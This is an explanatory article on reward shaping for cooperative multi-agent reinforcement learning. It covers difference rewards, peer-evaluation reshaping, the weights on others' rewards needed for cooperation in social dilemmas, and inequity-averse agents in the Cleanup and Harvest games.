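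If we compute the keeper's difference reward separately at each step, opening the gate earns it −1 at the first step. At the second step the gate is already open, so the picker would collect 10 apples with or without the keeper, and the keeper's difference reward is 0. Opening the gate therefore earns the keeper −1 in total and leaving it shut earns 0, so the keeper leaves it shut.

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues warn in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2014) that such cases must exist, because a difference reward is not generally potential-based. The designer could avoid the problem here by comparing whole episodes. Without the keeper, the gate would never open and the score would be 0, so opening it would earn the full 9. But the designer would have to simulate the whole episode without the keeper.

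Castellini and colleagues offer a proof that subtracting the average reward at every step leaves the expected direction of learning unchanged. They treat all the subtracted terms as independent of the agent's current action. In the orchard, though, the second subtracted term depends on that action, since it is 10 if the keeper opens the gate and 0 otherwise.

Li, Xie and Lu study this distortion, which they call "policy bias", in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*. Slides by Li and Xie (2022) show a compromise that subtracts less of the average reward at later steps. It multiplies the current step's average by a weight b between 0 and 1, the next step's by b², and so on. In the orchard, opening the gate is then better by 9 − 10b², so the keeper opens it if b is below about 0.95. A smaller b reduces the bias but leaves more of the other agents' noise in the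 signal.

Another approach applies the difference to expected future returns instead of immediate rewards. The COMA algorithm estimates the group's return from each joint action and subtracts the average over the agent's own alternatives. If the keeper opens the gate half the time, the returns of 9 and 0 average 4.5, so the keeper gets +4.5 for opening it and −4.5 for leaving it shut. However, the agents have to learn these returns, which Castellini and colleagues consider hard with more than a few agents because the estimates depend on everyone's actions and keep shifting during training. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes such counterfactual baselines as widely used.

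### Combining difference rewards with potentials

Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping in two ways, which preserve different things.

| Method | Reward for agent i | Equilibria it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual as Potential (CaP) | G + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the group's score without agent i | Those of the shared-reward game |
| Difference rewards with a potential (DRiP) | Dᵢ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the designer chooses Φ | Those of the difference-reward game |

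In the orchard, a keeper trained with CaP would still prefer to open the gate, while one trained with DRiP would still prefer to leave it shut, whatever potential is used.

In the first experiment, 100 agents spread out over five sections of a beach, each with an ideal capacity of 7. A section with x visitors scored x·e^(−x/7), and G was the sum of the sections' scores. With 20 visitors on each section, G is about 5.7. The best arrangement puts 7 visitors on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, which raises G to about 10.3.

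Under the difference reward, visitors on the packed section have no incentive to leave. Each one lowers the total by about 0.0003, but moving to a section that already has 7 visitors would lower it by 0.024. This is a good outcome if the designer wants the highest total. If the designer cares about the typical visitor, G is the wrong objective, and better credit assignment will only help the agents reach an outcome the designer doesn't want.

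Agents trained on their own section's score did poorly. Those trained on the group's reward, G, did better, and those trained on difference rewards did better still. DRiP did best of all, and in the single-step version it settled 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. CaP did better than G in every test. It did worse than a strong hand-made potential in the single-step version, but better when the task lasted five steps. Hand-made potentials were riskier, and one that drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections worsened the final result.

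In the second experiment, four agents observed four points near the corners of a grid, and only the best observation of each point counted towards G. Agents rewarded for their own observations did as well as those with difference rewards on a 10 × 10 grid, and better on a 100 × 100 grid. Devlin and colleagues explain that these agents rarely worked against each other, so selfish rewards did little harm and gave a clear signal. Adding a potential that drew agents away from the centre improved the result of difference rewards by 196%. Observations from more than 10 squares away were worth nothing, so the potential probably helped by giving agents a signal while they were still far from any target.

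### Agents with rewards of their own

Sometimes agents have separate rewards because, for example, they have different tasks or owners, but each is willing to give up some of its reward for the group. Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, call these settings semi-cooperative. They argue against summing the rewards because doing so brings back the credit assignment problem and hides differences in the agents' priorities.

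In their method, PED-DQN, each agent tells its peers whether a step went better or worse for it than it expected. Agent k sends the signal

zₖ = rₖ + γQₖ(next) − Qₖ(now),

where rₖ is its environment reward, Qₖ(now) is the return it expected from the action it took, and Qₖ(next) is the return it expects from the following step onwards. Every agent averages the signals it receives into a number Z and trains on its own reward plus βZ. A separate network, trained on the agent's environment reward alone, supplies the expectations.

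The last two terms of the signal resemble a potential-based bonus whose potential is the peer's expected return. If the peer's estimates stay fixed and it always takes the action it values most, those terms cancel over an episode and leave only the peer's reward. Each agent then optimises its own reward plus β times the average of its peers' rewards. When β = 1, this equals the group's total reward if there are two agents, but with eleven agents who are all peers, each peer's reward has only a tenth of the weight of the agent's own.

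Hostallero and colleagues demonstrated the method on a prisoner's dilemma in which exploiting a cooperator pays 4 instead of 5.

| Own action, other's action | Environment reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3.11 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0.10 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 1.11 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | −1.90 |

The agents defected at first and later learned to cooperate. The learned adjustment is about +0.1 for cooperating and −2.9 for defecting, whatever the other agent does. It therefore acts as a penalty of 3 for defecting, which is also how much a defection reduces the other agent's reward in this game. Cooperating now yields 2 more than defecting whether the other agent cooperates or defects, the same margin as if each agent received the group's total reward.

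In a larger test, eight agents in a ring passed gems to their neighbours, incurring a penalty for each pass, until each had its target number. Selfish agents had no reason to keep passing gems along once they had reached their own targets. PED-DQN earned the highest total reward. A version that shared immediate rewards instead of evaluations got worse after the first quarter of training. Hostallero and colleagues attribute this to the agents reacting too strongly to the penalty for passing gems. If the cancellation argument holds, both versions optimise roughly the same objective, and sharing evaluations mainly makes that objective easier to learn. But the evaluations depend on estimates that change during training, and there is no proof that the process converges.

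*Reputation-Filtered Reward Reshaping* (Raissouni, Bekhti and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to groups in which some peers give unreliable feedback. Each agent uses feedback only from the neighbours with the best reputations, four by default, and receives a potential-based bonus for staying near others. Apart from that bonus, each agent optimises its own reward plus the selected neighbours' evaluations, and the selection can change at every step.

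Reputation combines a record of past cooperation with a competence score, which is 1 divided by the neighbour's latest evaluation. The division is meant to favour agents whose predictions are accurate, but an evaluation of +0.01 gives a competence of 100, and one of −0.01 gives −100. Taken literally, the formula tends to remove the influence of neighbours for whom the last step went slightly badly, and their negative feedback is what would discourage harmful behaviour.

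The bonus for staying close also loses its guarantee early in training. To encourage exploration, the method drops the penalty for moving away from other agents but keeps a reduced reward for approaching them. An agent can then collect reward by repeatedly leaving and returning, much as the cyclist did. The method restores the full potential-based bonus after the exploration phase.

In a hunting game on a 13 × 13 grid, agents trained with the method earned 16% more reward than those trained with PED-DQN and 78% more than independent learners. Raissouni and colleagues also present a proof of stability, but they assume that every agent's policy approaches its optimum. Even if this is true, the optimum is for the agent's reshaped reward, and reaching it may not give the group its highest total reward.

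## How much must agents care about each other before they cooperate?

Agents can be trained selfishly on their own rewards, on the group's reward, or on a weighted mix of their own and others' rewards. A designer has two reasons to look for the smallest weight on others' rewards that produces cooperation. The more an agent's reward depends on others, the noisier its learning signal, and independent owners who agree to share rewards will want to keep as much of their own as they can.

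In a game with two agents, let w be the weight on the partner's reward. Agent i then maximises

Uᵢ = (1 − w)rᵢ + w rⱼ,

where rᵢ is its own environment reward and rⱼ is its partner's. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, at w = 0.5 it counts both rewards equally, and at w = 1 it ignores its own. Adding c times the partner's reward, as in the earlier tables, leads to the same choices as w = c/(1 + c), so c = ½ corresponds to w = ⅓ and c = 1 to w = 0.5.

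### Two thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma

The table shows the mixed reward at four weights.

| Own action, other's action | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At w = 0.1, defecting still gives an agent a higher reward, whether the other agent cooperates (4.5 versus 3) or defects (1 versus 0.5), so both agents defect, as selfish agents would. At w = 0.3, as with c = ½ earlier, the stable outcomes have one agent cooperating and the other defecting. At w = 0.5, as with c = 1, both cooperate.

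The agent's best choice switches from defecting to cooperating at w = 0.2 if its partner defects, and at w = 0.4 if its partner cooperates. Against a defector, cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 4, so it is the best choice when 4w is more than 1 − w. Against a cooperator, it lowers the agent's own reward by 2 and raises its partner's by 3, so it is the best choice when 3w is more than 2(1 − w). In general, the threshold is the agent's loss divided by the sum of that loss and the partner's gain.

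Raising the weight gradually therefore doesn't make these agents gradually more cooperative. Up to 0.2, their behaviour doesn't change. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the game becomes chicken, in which each agent would prefer the other to give way. The agent that gives way gets an environment reward of 0, less than the 1 it would get if both were selfish. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents randomise and cooperate with probability 5w − 1, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 over this range. But it is unstable, because if one agent cooperates slightly more often than that, the other does better to defect, and then the first does better to cooperate all the time.

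The intermediate game depends on the payoffs. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. Both thresholds are then 0.25, so the agents go straight from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If the reward for mutual defection is also raised from 1 to 1.5, the threshold against a cooperator stays at 0.25 but the threshold against a defector rises to 0.375. Between these thresholds, the game is a stag hunt, with one equilibrium where both cooperate and one where both defect. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) gives the general condition for prisoner's dilemmas in which an exploited cooperator gets 0. A weight just large enough to stop agents exploiting a cooperator resolves the whole dilemma if the reward for mutual defection is no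 more than the extra reward from exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with it, and otherwise leaves a stag hunt.

### The same threshold in three units

In the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 5 for exploitation, other published measures of how much agents must care about each other agree with the threshold of w = 0.4.

Willis and colleagues let each agent keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is still each agent's best choice whatever the others do. With two agents, s is 1 − w, so the self-interest level is 0.6.

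Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple α of the group's total reward to each agent's own reward. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some pure-strategy equilibrium gives the group its highest total. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates then gets 3 + 6α for cooperating and 5 + 5α for defecting, so cooperation holds when α is at least 2. This threshold equals the defector's gain (2) divided by the resulting reduction in the group's total (1). The agent gives its own reward a weight of 1 + α and its partner's a weight of α. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives the partner's reward a weight of w = α/(1 + 2α), which is 0.4 when α is 2.

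The measures give different results for some games. The table adds the version of the prisoner's dilemma with a payoff of 4 for exploitation, and the versions of chicken and the stag hunt that Willis and colleagues use. Their chicken game has payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting and 1 for being exploited. In the same order, their stag hunt has payoffs of 4, 1, 3 and 0.

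| Game | Cooperation is best whatever the other does above | Self-interest level | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, exploiting pays 5 | w = 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, exploiting pays 4 | w = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Chicken | w = ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 |
| Stag hunt | w = ⅓ | ⅔ | 0 |

Apt and Schäfer require only that the best outcome be an equilibrium. The stag hunt meets that requirement without any change to the rewards, so its selfishness level is 0. Willis and colleagues want to rule out every other outcome, which in the stag hunt requires the agents to give up a third of their rewards. A selfishness level of 0 therefore does not guarantee that selfish agents will cooperate.

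### Larger groups and graded choices

In larger groups, it matters who benefits when an agent cooperates. Suppose that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with n agents lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and gives the others a total of 3, split equally. Willis and colleagues' formula for the self-interest level then gives 3/(n + 2), which is 0.6 for three agents, 0.25 for ten and about 0.03 for a hundred. At every group size, each agent has to value a unit of another's reward at a third of a unit of its own. The self-interest level falls because there are more others to value.

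If each cooperator instead gives 3 to every other agent, cooperation is easier in larger groups. Apt and Schäfer's formula gives a selfishness level of 0.5 for two agents, 0.2 for three and about 0.04 for ten.

Equal sharing can also give each agent too small a stake in the rewards it affects. Suppose the agents form a ring and each can help only the next one. If everyone shares equally with everyone, the self-interest level falls as before. If each agent shares only with the one that helps it, every agent can keep 75% of its reward however large the ring is. Another limitation is that equal sharing can't assign agents different roles. Willis and colleagues describe a three-agent game in which the group does best if exactly two cooperate. With equal sharing, all three ways of choosing the defector can become equilibria, but the agents still have to settle on one. Unequal shares can make one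 arrangement the best choice for every agent, though each then keeps only 3/11 of its reward.

Some games have an infinite selfishness level. Apt and Schäfer's examples include Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. At the output that maximises joint profit, a tiny increase by one firm reduces joint profit by almost nothing but earns that firm a little more, so any weight on its own profit, however small, gives it an incentive to produce more.

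With two identical firms, constant unit costs and a straight-line demand curve, selfish firms produce 33% more than the joint optimum. At w = 0.4 they produce about 9% more. The firms never reach the optimum, but each increase in w brings them closer, without the jumps seen in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When cooperation is already stable

In the stag hunt, a social term has an easier job, because it only has to steer the agents towards an equilibrium that the game already has. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied how well it does this. In their basic experiments, hunting together paid 2, foraging paid 1, and they varied the payoff for hunting alone. With a payoff of −3 for the lone hunter, the game looks like this:

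| | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 2, 2 | −3, 1 |
| Forage | 1, −3 | 1, 1 |

If an agent believes that its partner will hunt with probability p, its expected reward is 2p − 3(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so hunting is better only if p is above 0.8. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's model, each agent starts with some belief, takes the best action given that belief, sees what its partner did and updates its belief. Two agents that both start with p above 0.8 hunt, confirm each other's expectations and keep hunting, while two that both start below 0.8 keep foraging.

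At w = 0.5, both mismatched outcomes are worth −1 to the agent, because a lone hunter gives some weight to its partner's safe meal and a forager gives some weight to its partner's injury. If the agent believes its partner will hunt with probability p, hunting is worth 2p − (1 − p) and foraging is worth −p + (1 − p), so hunting is better when p is above 0.4. For any weight w, hunting is better when p is above 0.8(1 − w).

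Peysakhovich and Lerer prove this for every symmetric two-action game in which hunting together gives the highest reward, hunting alone gives the lowest, and foraging gives at least as much when the partner hunts as when the partner forages. In these games, the range of starting beliefs that leads to joint hunting grows as either agent's weight increases. At some weight, hunting becomes at least as good as foraging whatever the partner does. In the table above that weight is 1, so w = 0.5 makes joint hunting more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

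How much caring about each other improves the agents' chances of cooperating depends on their initial beliefs. If these are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two selfish agents both start above their thresholds 4% of the time. This rises to 12% when one agent has w = 0.5 and to 36% when both do. The chance that both start below falls from 64% to 32% and then to 16%. In the remaining cases, one agent hunts and the other forages at first, and the result depends on which adjusts faster.

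An agent can get more reward for itself by caring about its partner. Suppose both start with a belief of 0.6. Two selfish agents would forage forever and get 1 each time. If one of them has w = 0.5, it hunts. It gets −3 at first, but its partner sees it hunting and grows more confident that it will hunt again. If the partner's belief passes 0.8 before the hunter's falls below 0.4, both end up hunting, and the hunter's environment reward is 2 from then on. If the partner doesn't learn, the hunter never recovers its early losses, and Peysakhovich and Lerer advise being selfish. In a prisoner's dilemma, the partner may learn to exploit the agent instead.

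Selfish pairs of agents trained on the table game often failed to hunt, and making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. Hunting together is also an equilibrium without the social term, so a designer could in principle remove the term once the agents hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing it would give the agents a reason to defect again.

A single prosocial agent had much less effect in some groups of five. Each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours in a network. In a star, where four outer agents each had only the central agent as a neighbour, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted. In a fully connected network, one prosocial agent had little effect on the result. The belief threshold helps explain the difference. When the centre of a star hunts, each outer agent sees its only neighbour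 hunting. In the fully connected network, a lone hunter is only a quarter of each other agent's neighbours, far below the 80% that a selfish agent needs with these payoffs.

Prosociality failed in the weak-link game even when all five agents were prosocial. Each agent chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. If the others all choose 1, an agent that goes from 1 to 2 lowers its own reward and leaves theirs unchanged, because the lowest effort is still 1. Giving weight to the others' rewards therefore provides no reason to raise its effort.

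Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested video-game-like versions, where the results depended on what the agents happened to discover while exploring. In one game, a young plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it, and a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents. Making one agent prosocial helped, because once that agent was waiting for plants to mature, its partner easily learned to wait too. In another game, the stag chased the nearest agent, and two agents had to step on it together. The chased agent tended to step on it alone, so even a prosocial agent learned to keep away, and making only one agent prosocial did little.

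### Measuring the threshold by training

In a game with many steps, nobody can read the threshold off a payoff table. For two agents, Roesch and colleagues propose finding the states in which they face a social dilemma, computing the selfishness level of each state and taking the highest. A single state that allows gross exploitation then sets the level for the whole game. They could not compute this level for the two apple-gathering games in their experiments, so they set α by hand. At α = 100, the group's reward was noticeably higher in both games. But an agent at that setting values another agent's apple at 100/101 of its own, so the result is weak evidence of how small the weight could be.

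Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the threshold by training agents at a series of levels. Their method has three steps:

1. **Learn to be selfish.** One agent learns the environment alone, and the experimenters then add others one at a time. Each agent has its own neural network and trains on its own reward.
2. **Share more and more.** The agents continue training while the experimenters lower the share s that each keeps, in stages, until everyone in effect receives the group's reward.
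3. **Find the largest share that works.** The estimate is the largest s at which the total reward is not statistically worse than at the best s.

Adding agents gradually gives them time to learn the environment before they have to deal with each other. Starting the agents off selfish makes the test harder. If agents with selfish habits still move to cooperation, they are probably no longer stuck in a selfish equilibrium. Willis and colleagues trained five groups in each environment, for 9,000 episodes per stage.

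They used three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. In Commons Harvest, seven agents share an orchard like the one Perolat and colleagues used, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. The table gives the mean total reward near the threshold for these two games.

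| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the orchard alive, but groups of five or more stripped it. Sharing rewards brought it back, and most of the recovery came in one jump, from 295 to 540, when s, the share of its own reward each agent keeps, fell from 0.33 to 0.29. The standard deviation fell from 171 to 45 at the same time because all five groups had recovered. Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. With seven agents, the 71% given away at s = 0.29 is split six ways, so an agent still values its own apple 2.5 times as much as any one other agent's.

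Results in Clean Up improved more gradually, and the estimate of 0.25 to 0.29 depends on the significance cut-off. The result at 0.29 was worse than the best with a p-value of 0.06, which counted as significant because Willis and colleagues had set the cut-off at 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the estimate would have been 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. In one recorded group, three selfish agents cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full-time, picked no apples and received only its share of the others' rewards.

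The third environment, Externality Mushrooms, was not a social dilemma. Five agents choose between red mushrooms, which give 1 to the eater, green ones, which give 2 divided among everyone, and blue ones, which give 3 divided among everyone else. Orange ones destroy red ones. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones later gets a share of the reward when others eat the new ones. Even a selfish agent therefore does better with green. Agents that started out in the full group ate red ones anyway, because the benefit came too late for them to discover it, while agents that went through the gradual introduction learned to eat green. The agents that ate red had a learning problem, which making them less selfish would not have fixed.

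These estimates depend on how the agents train. The share of its own reward that each agent kept fell during a single long training run, so agents had trained for longer by the time they reached lower levels. Willis and colleagues therefore trained new groups in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, starting from agents that had only played alone. Selfish groups again failed to cooperate. Groups at the estimated level cooperated and scored highest, ahead of groups that received the full team reward, perhaps because keeping more of its own reward gives each agent a clearer signal. Groups that kept slightly more than the estimated level also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The estimated level is best read as the amount of sharing agents need to break a habit of not cooperating, and agents without that habit may need less.

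### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

A suitable weight on group reward doesn't always exist. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman, 2021) points out that training on a fixed mixture of own and group reward cannot find some efficient outcomes, those where no agent can gain unless another loses.

Suppose exploiting a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gave a payoff of 7. The three efficient outcomes would be (7, 0), (0, 7) and (3, 3). The even outcome is a reasonable compromise, but its weighted sum is 3 whatever the weights, and at least one of the lopsided outcomes always scores 3.5 or more. If the game repeats, the agents could do better than (3, 3) by taking turns exploiting each other, which gives each an average of 3.5. With equal weights, taking turns scores no higher than letting one agent win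 every time.

Agents with separate mixed rewards can still end up at (3, 3), but only if w is above 4/7, which means each agent cares more about the other than about itself. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that with weights close to 1, an agent may learn a policy that is bad for both itself and the group. When w is at most 0.5, an agent gives up some of its own reward only if doing so raises the total.

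Ivanov and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate the fairness problem. A fully cooperative car would wait at a crossroads indefinitely if that lowered the average travel time. In their experiments, fully social agents sometimes concentrated all the reward in one agent, while agents that put some weight on their own reward did not give it up in this way. In some cases the less social agents were also more efficient. Ivanov and colleagues also tried maximising the reward of the worst-off agent instead of the sum of all rewards. This could work if the agents compared expected long-term returns. Comparing rewards at every step would require an even split at each step, when an even split over time is enough.

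Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, replace the weighted sum with a curved one. For positive returns, each agent maximises

U = [(1 − w)Rᵢ^ρ + w Rⱼ^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two agents' returns and ρ is at most 1. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, uneven outcomes count for less. With equal weights and ρ = 0.5, (3, 3) is still worth 3, but (7, 0) is worth only 1.75.

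They tested this on a two-agent version of the river-cleaning game in which the cleaning tool failed half the time. Agents trained on the plain average of both rewards always split into one that cleaned and one that ate. With the curved sum, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten, and the total reward per step was 0.31 instead of 0.18. Because having both agents clean also gave the higher total, the plain average would have ranked it first too. The agents trained on the average failed to find it, so the result doesn't quite demonstrate the problem that Ivanov and colleagues describe.

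Wei and colleagues chose the coefficients by search and settled on w = 0.7, which puts more than twice as much weight on the partner as on the agent itself. With ρ fixed at 0.6, agents cleaned more and divided the cleaning more evenly as w rose from 0.1 to 0.9. When w was close to 1, both work and rewards were divided much less equally.

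## What do agents learn when they are penalised for unequal rewards?

A mixed reward gives an agent a reason to raise its partner's reward no matter how much the partner already has. Under inequity aversion, an agent instead loses reward when it earns less or more than the others. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the formula in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games often share money or pay to punish others.

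### Envy and guilt

In a group of N agents with rewards r₁ to r_N, agent i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents. The coefficient α sets the penalty for being behind, and β sets the penalty for being ahead. Researchers often call the two penalties envy and guilt, which are only labels for terms in a formula.

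With two agents, at most one penalty applies at a time. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) writes out the two cases:

- **Behind:** Uᵢ = (1 + α)rᵢ − αrⱼ
- **Ahead:** Uᵢ = (1 − β)rᵢ + βrⱼ

An agent that is ahead therefore has a mixed reward with w = β. An agent that is behind puts a negative weight on its partner's reward, so its reshaped reward rises when its partner's reward falls.

The table applies the formula to the prisoner's dilemma.

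| Own action, other's action | Environment reward | Guilt only (β = 0.5) | Guilt and envy (β = 0.5, α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperating becomes the better reply to a cooperator once β is above 0.4, the same threshold as for w. But defecting remains the better reply to a defector whatever the coefficients, because mutual defection gives both agents the same reward and so carries no penalty. Guilt therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium. With β = 0.5, an agent does better by cooperating only if it thinks its partner is more than 67% likely to cooperate. Adding envy with α = 1 raises that to 92%. Envy can help only in games where agents can punish those who are ahead.

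Fehr and Schmidt argued that people mind being behind more than being ahead, but the evidence is mixed. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports that 68% of the participants who made choices had a larger fitted coefficient for guilt (aversion to being ahead) than for envy (aversion to being behind).

### From single payoffs to streams of rewards

The formula assumes that each agent receives one payoff. In a Markov game, agents earn rewards at different moments, and a comparison at a single step would make whoever ate an apple last look rich. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time. For each agent j, the total at step t is

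eⱼ(t) = γλeⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where λ controls how fast old rewards fade. Every agent observes all the totals. They replace the rewards inside the two penalties, while the first term of the utility remains the agent's current reward.

An agent is penalised for the same lead at every step until the lead fades, so even a small guilt coefficient can produce a large total penalty. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and a guilt coefficient of β = 0.05. Suppose an apple puts an agent 1 ahead of everyone else. With this β, if γλ is 0.9, the penalties add up to 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.0405 + … = 0.5, before discounting. If γλ is 0.98, they add up to 2.5, which is more than the reward for the apple.

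### Cleaning a river and policing an orchard

Hughes and colleagues tested the penalties on groups of five agents in two games, where each apple gives a reward of 1.

Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, is about providing a public good. No apples grow when waste in the river is above a certain level. Each episode starts just above that level, so nobody earns anything until someone cleans. Cleaning itself earns no reward.

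The challenge in Harvest is to spare a shared orchard, which regrows like the one in Perolat and colleagues' experiments. At each step, a picked apple grows back with a probability of 5% if three or more apples remain nearby, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one and zero if there are none. An apple therefore takes 20 steps on average to return with three neighbours, and 200 with one.

In both games, an agent can fine another with a beam. A hit lowers the reward of the agent that fired by 1 and the target's by 50, and a miss changes neither reward.

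Each penalty worked well in only one of the games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-like agents reached a much higher collective return than selfish ones, and two of the five did most of the cleaning. Envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it, but envy helped a lot. A single envy-like agent among four selfish ones fined the others for overharvesting, and the orchard survived.

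Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what agents learn from each penalty. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because that gives the others more apples to eat. A fine may push an agent to try something new, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, the guilt penalty depends on an arrangement of apples that changes from moment to moment, so an agent learns little from it about which apple to leave, whereas a fine arrives just when the agent overharvests.

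The behaviour that agents learn first also matters, because guilt deters defection only if enough of the group already cooperates. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d, a cooperator earns a smaller amount c, and a fraction x of a large group cooperates. The defector then earns x(d − c) more than the group's average, so guilt cancels the gain from defecting only when β times x reaches 1. Here β is the total of all the penalties that follow a lead, as a multiple of that lead. If β is 2.5, as in the example above, at least 40% of the group must already be cooperating. According to Hughes and colleagues, early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Policing, by contrast, needs defectors to punish, and these are present in Harvest from the start.

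They also delayed the penalties, and the benefit disappeared for both guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. A delay affects the timing of the penalties far more than their size, so the penalties must have worked partly as a learning aid. The damage from eating the last apple in a patch builds up over hundreds of steps, too slowly for a learner to trace it back to one action, while the penalty is immediate. Inequity aversion thus serves both purposes of shaping by changing which behaviour is best and making that behaviour easier to learn.

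### What the penalties cost

In Harvest, the envy-like agents kept the orchard productive but lost huge amounts of reward to fines, which a designer who counted only apples would have missed. Every hit with the beam lowers the group's total reward by 51, the value of 51 apples.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, later tested the same reward in Commons Harvest, with seven agents instead of five and a different learning algorithm. Selfish groups earned 211 on average, while inequity-averse groups earned −1,935. The inequity-averse average is very uncertain (the 95% interval is ±4,576), but only fines from the beam can push the total below zero. The benefit disappeared because the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. In Cleanup, the reward still helped, with inequity-averse groups of five earning 964 and selfish groups 248.

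Guilt has a different weakness in that selfish agents can exploit it. An agent with a guilt-like penalty cleans while a selfish one eats, and the selfish one has no incentive to change. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

Hughes and colleagues also built small two-player games to isolate the effect of each penalty. In one, the players sit in separate rooms, and the left room holds twice as many apples as the right. The player on the right can press a button that destroys every apple the other has not yet collected, but gains no apples by pressing it. Selfish agents never pressed the button, while envy-like agents did. In another game, guilt-like agents gave away their own apples. Hughes and colleagues count such behaviour in the model's favour because people in laboratory experiments also give up money to reduce inequality, but for a designer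 who wants high rewards, the destroyed apples are a loss.

### Levelling down

Philosophers call it levelling down when equality increases only because the better-off lose. Suppose two agents can end up with rewards of (10, 4) or (3, 3). With an envy coefficient α of 5, the poorer agent values the first outcome at 4 − 5 × 6 = −26 and the second at 3, so it prefers the outcome that is worse for both. It would even prefer (−25, −25) to (10, 4). Any α above 1/6 is enough to make it prefer (3, 3) to (10, 4).

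Guilt can have the same effect by making the richer agent stop earning. In the original formula this can't happen if β is below 1, because an agent that is ahead still keeps a share 1 − β of any further reward. When the penalty uses running totals, an agent can be penalised repeatedly for one apple, and those penalties can add up to more than the apple's reward. In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues found that agents with a strong guilt penalty stopped eating and harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. The 964 came from agents with a weak penalty.

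They attribute this to comparing only past rewards. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has been cleaning, although apples are about to grow for the cleaner too. In their alternative, each agent estimates the others' rewards from what it sees them do, and adds the future reward it would expect in their position. Groups trained this way earned 1,353, every agent did about a fifth of the cleaning, and the poorest earned 252 instead of 96. These agents could see the whole map, however. With only a 15 × 15 window, agents trained the same way earned nothing, because their estimates of future reward became unreliable and they reacted to reward gaps that did not exist.

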